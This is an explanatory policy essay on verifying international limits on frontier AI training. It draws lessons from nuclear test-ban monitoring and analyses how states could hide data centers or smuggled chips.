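The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty avoided the problem by restricting what inspectors could learn. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, but it eventually realized that it could not accept them at its own facilities. It and the Soviet Union later settled on narrower access. At one missile factory, the United States planned to use a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides had to know what the sensor could not detect, because an undisclosed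 increase in its sensitivity could have revealed those details.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. They examine 24 military technologies, focusing on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections of a widely used technology are more likely to expose unrelated secrets.

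Nuclear facilities are hard to classify as civilian or military, but they are fairly isolated from other industries, so states have been willing to let inspectors in. Warships belong to a large and sensitive industry, but anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, so intrusive inspections are less necessary. Technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites, fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone". The only agreement it finds in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

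AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone, though Vaynman and Volpe exclude microprocessors from their data because the chips are components rather than weapons. Daley is somewhat more hopeful, placing frontier AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is a visible industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but the same machines may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

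A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to missiles becoming easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets, as the missiles moved into hardened silos while the rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a verifier may gain as much by making permitted AI work look different from forbidden work as by improving its sensors. For example, an agreement could require large inference services to use clusters with network connections too slow for large training runs.

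### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. The AI systems that help a verifier detect forbidden training can also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing capacity from records that seem harmless. Future systems might infer more from the data the verifier has stored, so the inspected state restricts access. Political opponents of the agreement then use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state still more worried about espionage.

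Whether this process prevents an agreement depends on whether better analysis improves espionage faster than it improves verification. Suppose a verifier needs 40 units of access to data centers, and the inspected state can tolerate 60. An improvement that makes each unit 25 percent more useful for both verification and espionage would lower these figures to 32 and 48. An agreement would still be possible, though within a narrower range. If the same improvement instead doubled what each unit revealed to spies, the inspected state could tolerate only 30 units, which is less than the 32 the verifier needs.

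Daley does not claim to know which of these rates is higher. As a remedy, he proposes filterability, which means designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filters inside a data center also don't limit what satellites and spies can learn from outside.

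Cankaya's design applies this idea to sensors as well as records. Sensors that watch for suspicious radio or sound signals send the verifier only an alarm. Both sides may check at random that these sensors behave as specified, so neither can secretly make them more sensitive.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses how to develop verification tools through research that both countries trust. Such research would be difficult if either country insisted on using instruments the other could not examine.

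### Matching the secret to the kind of monitoring

National technical means and cooperative monitoring therefore call for different secrets.

| What the verifier might hide | National technical means | Cooperative monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| That a sensor exists | Hide particular methods, but let it be known that such methods exist | Disclose |
| Where it is | Hide | Disclose |
| When it samples, and what | Hide | Disclose the rate, but choose times and records at random |
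| Its detection threshold | Publish a believable range | Disclose the sensor's greatest sensitivity, but vary the alarm setting |

A verifier loses little by keeping its satellites and informants secret, because the other side would not normally expect to examine them. But it must reveal enough to make the risk of detection believable. For example, it could occasionally release evidence from methods that other countries also have, or that an evader could not easily counter.

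If the inspected state found a hidden sensor inside a data center, the agreement could collapse. The verifier can instead keep the evader uncertain by using random choices that neither side knows in advance. For example, a power meter could record its readings for a month and produce commitments to them, and the two sides could then draw the alarm setting in a public lottery. A secure computer would check the readings against that setting and report only whether any had exceeded it. The evader would face much the same uncertainty as in the last row of the year-long example, and the inspected state would know the limit of what the meter could reveal. However, alarms could be delayed by up to a month, and there would be more false alarms whenever the lottery produced a low setting.

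The verifier can use this method only where the inspected state has let it install a meter. An undeclared data center has no meter and no record to sample, so the verifier has to rely more on national technical means and on the evader's uncertainty about how much those means can detect.

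## The dispute over detecting nuclear tests

Governments have argued since the late 1950s about whether a country could test nuclear weapons without other countries noticing. The main sensor for detecting such tests is the seismometer, which records vibrations in the ground. This dispute has lasted longer than any other about evasion and detection, and it has produced the most evidence, including experiments with muffled nuclear explosions.

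### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs agreed on the outline of a worldwide network to monitor nuclear tests. Later that year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on banning all such tests. Within months, American data from new underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In 1959, American researchers added that a country could muffle a test by detonating the bomb in a large underground cavity.

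A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a well-contained underground test may produce nothing detectable abroad except a tremor. The obvious remedy was for inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

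The number of inspections seems to have mattered less than the number of ambiguous tremors. Suppose seismometers record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections have a 3 percent chance of reaching the test, and seven have a 7 percent chance. If better seismology reduced the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors first.

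In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections, and the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

A nuclear device that explodes in a tightly packed hole melts and crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, so the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller the waves become. Once the walls spring back fully, a larger cavity doesn't weaken the waves any further. If the explosion is too powerful for its cavity, much of the reduction is lost.

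Early theory was generous to the evader. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* compared a calculated 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with a real test of the same yield in volcanic rock, and arrived at a factor of about 300. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

On December 3, 1966, the United States tried the method in the Sterling experiment, exploding a 0.38-kiloton nuclear device in a Mississippi salt cavity that a larger explosion had created two years earlier. The US National Research Council's report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the measured decoupling factor as about 72, so the seismic signal resembled that of an explosion of about 5 tons. Calculations just before the test had predicted a factor of about 125.

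People have quoted a factor of 70 ever since, often for explosions far larger than Sterling. The only larger example is from 1976, when the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to muffle the explosion fully and reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling later gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, so an evader who relied on them would have produced a signal about four times as strong as expected.

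Muffling is also less effective at high frequencies. Fully muffling a 10-kiloton explosion is calculated to weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but only about 15 at ten vibrations a second. Modern stations close enough to the source often record signals at twenty vibrations a second, at least in regions where seismic waves travel well.

### The case against a ban and the case for it

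Skeptics took Sterling as proof that a state could hide a nuclear explosion. They argued that a ban that missed some explosions would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. Some feared that Russia and China would keep their weapons reliable through secret tests while the American stockpile decayed. An evader could also choose how much risk to take, and the National Research Council agreed that a determined evader would test only at yields it thought unlikely to be detected.

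Supporters of a ban replied that muffling an explosion is only one part of hiding it. The evader needs suitable geology and has to dig a very large cavity without satellites detecting the work or the excavated material. It has to contain radioactive gases, which have leaked from many underground tests, and keep everyone involved quiet. It also has to predict the yield accurately, because an explosion larger than expected may be too large for the cavity to muffle. If there were six such requirements and the evader had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each, it would have only a 26 percent chance of meeting them all.

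An evader would find it difficult to rehearse because a practice nuclear explosion is itself a forbidden test. The council knew of no muffled nuclear explosion in a salt cavity mined for the purpose. The evader would have to extrapolate from a few nuclear explosions, most of them decades old, and from chemical explosions that may not behave the same way.

This reply is most convincing against a country with little testing experience. The council judged Russia and China the most capable of testing in secret, and their chances of meeting each requirement are not really independent, because the same experience helps with several of them. Even so, the council did not consider it credible that any country of concern to the United States could hide a test of 1 to 10 kilotons by muffling it by a factor of 50 to 100.

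Another idea was to hide a test among the explosions at a large mine. Mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence of small blasts, which shake the ground much less than a single explosion of the same total size. To avoid standing out, a nuclear test would need to stay below about 10 percent of the mine's total charge. The frequent blasting that makes a mine attractive as cover also gives seismologists many examples of its normal signals, which helps them spot anything unusual.

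### The Senate vote and the National Academies

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999 with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Verification was one reason, but senators also debated whether the United States could maintain its own weapons without testing, and how much other countries could gain from tests too small to detect.

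General John Shalikashvili, who was advising the president on the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study these questions. Its panel, which included three former directors of American nuclear weapons laboratories, reported in 2002. Arms Control Today's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reprints the panel's summary. The table compares the panel's main thresholds for underground tests with those of the 2012 study.

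| Situation | Finding | Year |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at evasion, hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America | Sensors can identify an explosion down to 0.1 kilotons | 2002 |
| Evasion, all factors considered | An evader cannot confidently hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons | 2002 |
| Evasion on the same four landmasses, with at most a 10% risk of detection | The evader must stay below 1 kiloton, even with full muffling | 2012 |
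| Evasion at a well-monitored location | Credible only up to a few hundred tons | 2012 |

The first two rows assume a complete international network, and the last two cover only that network and other openly available data. Identifying an explosion also doesn't prove that it was nuclear. For tests below a few kilotons, the 2002 panel thought that proof might require either escaped radioactive material or an on-site inspection.

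Both panels also asked what an evader could achieve below these thresholds. The 2002 panel concluded that Russia and China could add little to the threat they already posed, while less experienced countries would struggle both to hide small tests and to learn much from them. The 2012 committee thought that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons outside their existing experience, and that sensors would probably detect these tests despite attempts to hide them. But it thought countries with little experience might use undetected tests to develop crude weapons that threatened their region.

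The need for several tests helps the verifier, which is consistent with the single-detection argument. If each test has an independent 10 percent risk of detection, five tests have a 41 percent risk of at least one detection. The risk would be lower if the tests shared a site and a method.

### The public network and secret American sensors

The treaty's international network has 307 certified stations and laboratories out of a planned 337. They monitor vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. In the National Research Council's judgment, American national technical means are better, but the United States may be unable to use them in diplomacy because they are largely classified. The international network gives countries common evidence to discuss when the United States does not want to share its own.

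The 2002 panel came close to saying that secrecy about these capabilities deters cheating. It considered a state that tested in the atmosphere or at the ocean surface, where others would notice the explosion but might not know who was responsible. The panel wrote that American and other national sensors might identify the culprit "without being predictable by the evader". It also warned that evaders would have to account for seismic networks that scientists run for their own research.

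These remarks explain why an evader might hesitate, but they are not evidence that any government ever gave up a test for this reason. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a government that decides against a secret test has little reason to announce it. The value of secret sensors in this dispute therefore remains a plausible inference.

### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has a nuclear test site. American officials suspected a nuclear test, and their accusation became public later that month. Richards and Kim (1997) wrote in *Nature* that seismologists needed only days to locate the event in an area where it could only have been an earthquake. But according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the event happened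 below the Kara Sea, 130 kilometers from the test site, and the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion.

The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) states that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya that month. Russia described them as subcritical tests, which the treaty permits because they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. This coincidence is part of the explanation, because analysts who already knew of activity at the site had more reason than usual to suspect a tremor nearby.

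An outside panel convened by the CIA's director decided that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, but would not say whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The panel thought the affair showed how hard it is to identify very small tests. Many seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University said there was a strong consensus among experts in four countries that it was a small earthquake, and Arms Control Today's *Testing the CTB Regime* pointed to a tiny aftershock in the same place, which is typical of earthquakes. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a Washington Post article from that October, reported that some officials and scientists blamed the delay partly on distrust of Russia and reluctance to admit a mistake.

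The seismologists had the better case about the tremor, which the sensors had detected and located well. But the panel was right that very small experiments are a separate problem, because a lack of seismic signals from Novaya Zemlya cannot show that the experiments there were subcritical.

### The American accusation of 2026

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of hiding its tests by decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. DiNanno added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing,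 which President Trump had announced in October 2025.

The treaty organization replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this conclusion. On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

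In a further statement that day, the treaty organization (CTBTO, 2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that level. The data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

Independent researchers have not settled the matter. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region, but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The signal's wave pattern could fit an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign of a test that day. This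 is weak evidence against a test, because a muffled underground test might leave little to photograph.

The tremor may not have come from an explosion at all. If it did, formulas in the 2012 report that relate magnitude to yield suggest that an ordinary underground explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 20 to 50 tons, although such estimates are very rough for events this small. If a cavity in rock reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield could have been anywhere from 400 tons to 2 kilotons.

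Reanalysis may still narrow the range. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes comparing the shapes of recorded waves to find events that routine processing missed. Known tests at the same site can provide patterns for such comparisons.

The treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve a dispute like this one. The National Research Council thought an inspection would probably find evidence of any test above about 0.1 kilotons if inspectors knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. But the treaty is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

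### How much verification is adequate

The two governments cannot settle by measurement alone whether a network that misses tests of a few hundred tons is good enough. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification politics whose work Daley summarizes, argues that judging verification "adequate" is a political decision. The measurable limits of sensors and the costs of evasion constrain that decision but do not determine it. Opponents of a test ban could assume that an evader would have ideal geology and perfect containment, then treat any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters could emphasize how much might go wrong for the evader.

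The 2002 panel used a standard that made imperfect detection easier to accept. It asked how much of the benefit of a ban that every country obeyed would remain if some countries cheated in ways the sensors could not detect, and how that compared with having no ban. It concluded that very little of the benefit would be lost, and that unrestricted testing by many countries would be much more dangerous. A senator who wanted to detect every explosion could accept all the panel's measurements and still reject the treaty.

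*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), applies this history to AI. Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking when they design verification, though they recognize that this becomes harder as the possible consequences grow. They also think that politics, at home and abroad, has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Their advice is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's practice of designing AI verification against the most capable state, if designers test a system against a formidable opponent without requiring it to defeat every imaginable one.

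Panda and McKeon also warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, whereas arms-control verification takes place between states. Negotiators need to settle definitions and procedures in detail, and technical work should begin even when an agreement looks unlikely. The test ban is a precedent for starting early, because an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system.

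### What carries over to AI

The Academies' most useful method for AI verification is to compare the largest violation an evader can hide with the smallest one worth committing. In nuclear testing, this comparison favored the verifier, at least for advanced weapons, because hidden tests had to stay at about a kiloton or less, while new strategic designs required several larger tests. An AI verifier similarly needs to know whether a training run small enough to escape detection could still be dangerous.

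Any such advantage is less likely to last for AI. A kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard now as it did in 1963, and seismology has improved greatly. AI violations, however, need less and less computing, so a detection threshold that was low enough when the parties signed an agreement could later be too high.

The states best able to hide nuclear tests, Russia and China, already had advanced weapons and so had relatively little to gain from small secret tests. This part of the argument for a test ban probably fails for AI, because the states best able to hide a large project are likely to be those closest to the frontier, where a secret advance could be worth the most.

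An AI evader could also rehearse more easily, by practicing on a small cluster that the agreement permits. But a large training run lasts for weeks or months, which gives the verifier more chances to notice it than a momentary explosion does.

Seismic waves also cross borders, so stations in several countries can record the same explosion without the testing country's permission. No comparable signal reveals what a data center's chips are computing, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to produce much of their shared evidence through cooperative monitoring. Without that monitoring, a government accusing another of secret training might have only intelligence to offer, and other countries would have even less evidence for checking the claim than the two faint tremors of June 2020 provided.

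AI verifiers would also have less time to resolve doubts. The United States made its public accusation more than five years after the suspected test. In that time, an AI evader would probably have replaced the suspected model several times.

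## Finding undeclared data centers and diverted chips

A verifier can look for the chips, electricity, cooling, building and staff that a secret data center needs, but the data center sends out no signal that crosses borders as reliably as a seismic wave. How much there is to find depends mainly on the size of the project.

### How big a hidden project has to be

To train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, an evader needs about 29,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking, for a total of about 40 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to the research group's mapping of data centers, assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent. It also assumes that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $1.5 billion here. Epoch AI's *Data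 centers* compares a site of just under 50 megawatts to a small city such as Albany, New York.

The largest sites are now much bigger than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of that data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its peak speed matches that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the same useful speed per chip as in the example, Colossus 2 could finish the example run in two and a half days, or perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. To secretly carry out a frontier run of that size in the same time, an evader would need 40 times as many chips as in the example.

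Secretly deploying a finished model can take far fewer chips and far less power than training one. One copy may run on tens of chips, and 50 chips draw about 70 kilowatts, less than 0.2 percent of what the training site uses. The model is a file, so an evader that has stolen or kept a forbidden model can skip the training. Copies of the model don't need to communicate with one another, so the evader can run them in different buildings.

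A secret deployment leaves more evidence the more it is used. Running about 580 copies of the model would take as many chips as the training run, and any outside customer could report the service. A verifier could reasonably hope to find a deployment on that scale, but not a few copies inside a laboratory or an intelligence agency.

### Spreading out and shrinking

Developers used to need one enormous site for a large training run because the chips had to exchange so much data, but this is becoming less true. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centers that uses bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently.

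If the evader divided the 29,000 chips among 20 sites, each would have 1,450 chips and draw about 2 megawatts. Suppose a single large site had a 50 percent chance of detection, and each small site would be detected independently of the others. Splitting the chips would then lower the risk of any site being found only if each small site's chance of detection were below 3.4 percent, or about 15 times lower than the large site's. Satellites might well be that much worse at spotting small sites, but informants probably wouldn't be, because every site needs its own technicians. On the other hand, a verifier that found one small site would have found only 5 percent of the chips, which could look like a minor breach.

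More efficient training weakens every kind of trace. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by two thirds each year, then after three years about 1,100 chips could do the work of the 29,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

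### Counting the chips

Chip production is the most promising place to start. So few factories make advanced AI chips that a verifier could compare their output with the chips it can locate.

The comparison has to be very accurate. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The example project would use 0.2 percent of them, so a 1 percent error would leave 150,000 chips unexplained, enough for five such projects. The public figures, which Epoch AI compiled from financial reports and analysts' estimates, are much less precise than that.

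Inspectors inside the factories could record every chip instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes similar rules, under which manufacturers and buyers would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. This should work well for new chips. For chips already sold, the verifier would have to rely on old customer records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips.

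A state might also make undeclared chips, though the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory. This is reassuring about a race between the Chinese and American chip industries, but 11 percent of Nvidia's output would still be far more than a hidden project needs.

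### Looking for the building

Epoch AI's researchers recognize a modern AI data center by its cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation, a combination rare in warehouses and factories. They usually start with a lead. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there, found likely buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes nuclear inspectors finding suspect sites similarly, starting with tips from intelligence agencies.

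Searching satellite images without a lead is expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so one complete survey would cost at least $144 million, and images sharp enough to show individual fans would probably cost much more. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite can show land clearing and new buildings, which narrows the search unless the evader uses an existing building.

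Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of a site's size. Epoch AI used seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha to calculate a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. Even the normal margin of error for a declared 1,000-megawatt campus would be large enough to hide 40 megawatts.

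The example project is also near or below the size at which these methods work well. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller sites may occupy ordinary buildings and show no clear signs. Some larger sites are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

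Electricity records could help narrow the search. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings that could hold the project, and image analysis flags 90 percent of data centers but also 2 percent of other buildings. Inspectors would face about 400 false leads. If electricity records independently flagged 90 percent of data centers and 5 percent of other buildings, only about 20 of those false leads would remain. Inspectors could visit that many, but there would be only an 81 percent chance that both methods flagged the hidden site. The chance would be lower if the evader had chosen a building with an innocent reason to use a lot of power.

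### What Epoch AI's map finds and misses

Public mapping has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI's current map covered about 15 percent of global AI computing, at 13 American sites, when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 44 percent, at 86 sites, and the estimate for December 3 was 46 percent. The 15 percent figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cited is therefore out of date.

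The latest estimate of the map's coverage has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI computing could be missing from it. Most of the missing computing is probably not secret, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together account for a significant amount of computing.

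Only three of the map's 86 sites were in China, where an American verifier would most need coverage. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low count to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. The map also often cannot show who is using the chips at the sites it covers.

Epoch AI also depends heavily on owners announcing their projects, applying for permits and publishing environmental reports. An evader would do none of these things, so Epoch AI's coverage is weak evidence about the chance of finding a secret site. An intelligence agency would have intercepted communications, informants and better images, and a verifier under an agreement would also have a list of declared sites to exclude from its findings.

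### People who know about the site

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes people as the part of any security project most likely to leak information. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Soviet spies still infiltrated it, though the bomb was finished on schedule for use in the war.

A 40-megawatt data center would need a tiny fraction of that workforce, and most of the workers would not know what the chips were for. A verifier could help even these workers recognize an undeclared site by publishing the list of declared ones. An electrician who has never heard of a training threshold could notice that a building full of AI servers isn't on the list.

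### Chip smuggling as a test

American export controls offer the best evidence so far of what happens when someone tries to move large numbers of chips unnoticed. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Allen told Congress in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. That summer, reporters interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), sellers often used simple tactics such as false labels and foreign shell companies.

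Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing and 3 percent of the world's. It would be enough for about 23 of the example projects, though the chips went to many different buyers.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them because some allegations may be false, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each probably sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them. This gives about 700,000.

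Citing the first result as proof that most smuggling escapes notice would be circular, because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to produce it. It chose a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method doesn't use this assumption. If all the allegations were true, they would account for 40 percent of its median estimate, but its range is so wide that the share could be anywhere from 12 to 100 percent.

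Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar to Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though they explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation had been proved when Epoch AI published its estimate. The Megaspeed comparison is still a good example of what a treaty verifier would do, since it needed only import records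 and a count of processors.

Smuggling therefore worked at scale, even after outsiders noticed it. They knew by mid-2024 that large networks existed, but Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times its estimate of 159,000 for 2024. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which made smuggling more profitable. Detection also tended to come late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, which helps investigators count the chips but doesn't recover them. By then, an evader could have finished a 100-day training run.

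Smuggling also seems to have been cheap. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge, so the export controls didn't reliably double what a buyer paid for a chip. At $25,000 per H100, roughly the price in several of Epoch's cases, the buyer of 29,000 chips would pay an extra $360 million to $725 million. Some of that premium reflects profit and scarcity, so concealment itself cost less.

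### Why an agreement could do better or worse

The smuggling record may understate how well verification could work, because enforcement was weak. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds that exporters must trace buyers down the supply chain but that gaps in enforcement remain, especially for intermediaries. Inside China, selling the restricted chips is legal. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that newer rules allowing some sales depend on audits in China, where the United States has little leverage. Under an agreement, China would itself have promised to account for its chips and admit inspectors, so a refusal would be evidence against it.

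In other ways, the record overstates how easy it would be to detect a secret state project. Journalists can find smugglers partly because smugglers have to find customers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and acknowledges that schemes run entirely by the end user are harder to observe. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to trace at least 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, and trade data to find 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. A secret state project would be unlikely to publish its purchases, and it could leave chips it already owned out of its declaration.

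Learning that chips have entered a country is also much easier than finding the building they went to. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme for identifying customers, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. The smuggling cases give a verifier reason to suspect that a hidden site exists, but they rarely reveal where it is.

### Covert projects in Plan A

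The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much a state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They place chip factories under joint supervision, trace existing chips and move almost all of them to data centers that both sides can audit.

The group's covert-project analysis, quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. With competent American enforcement, the analysis estimates an 80 percent chance that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

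Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says in his Astral Codex Ten summary that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project similarly argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

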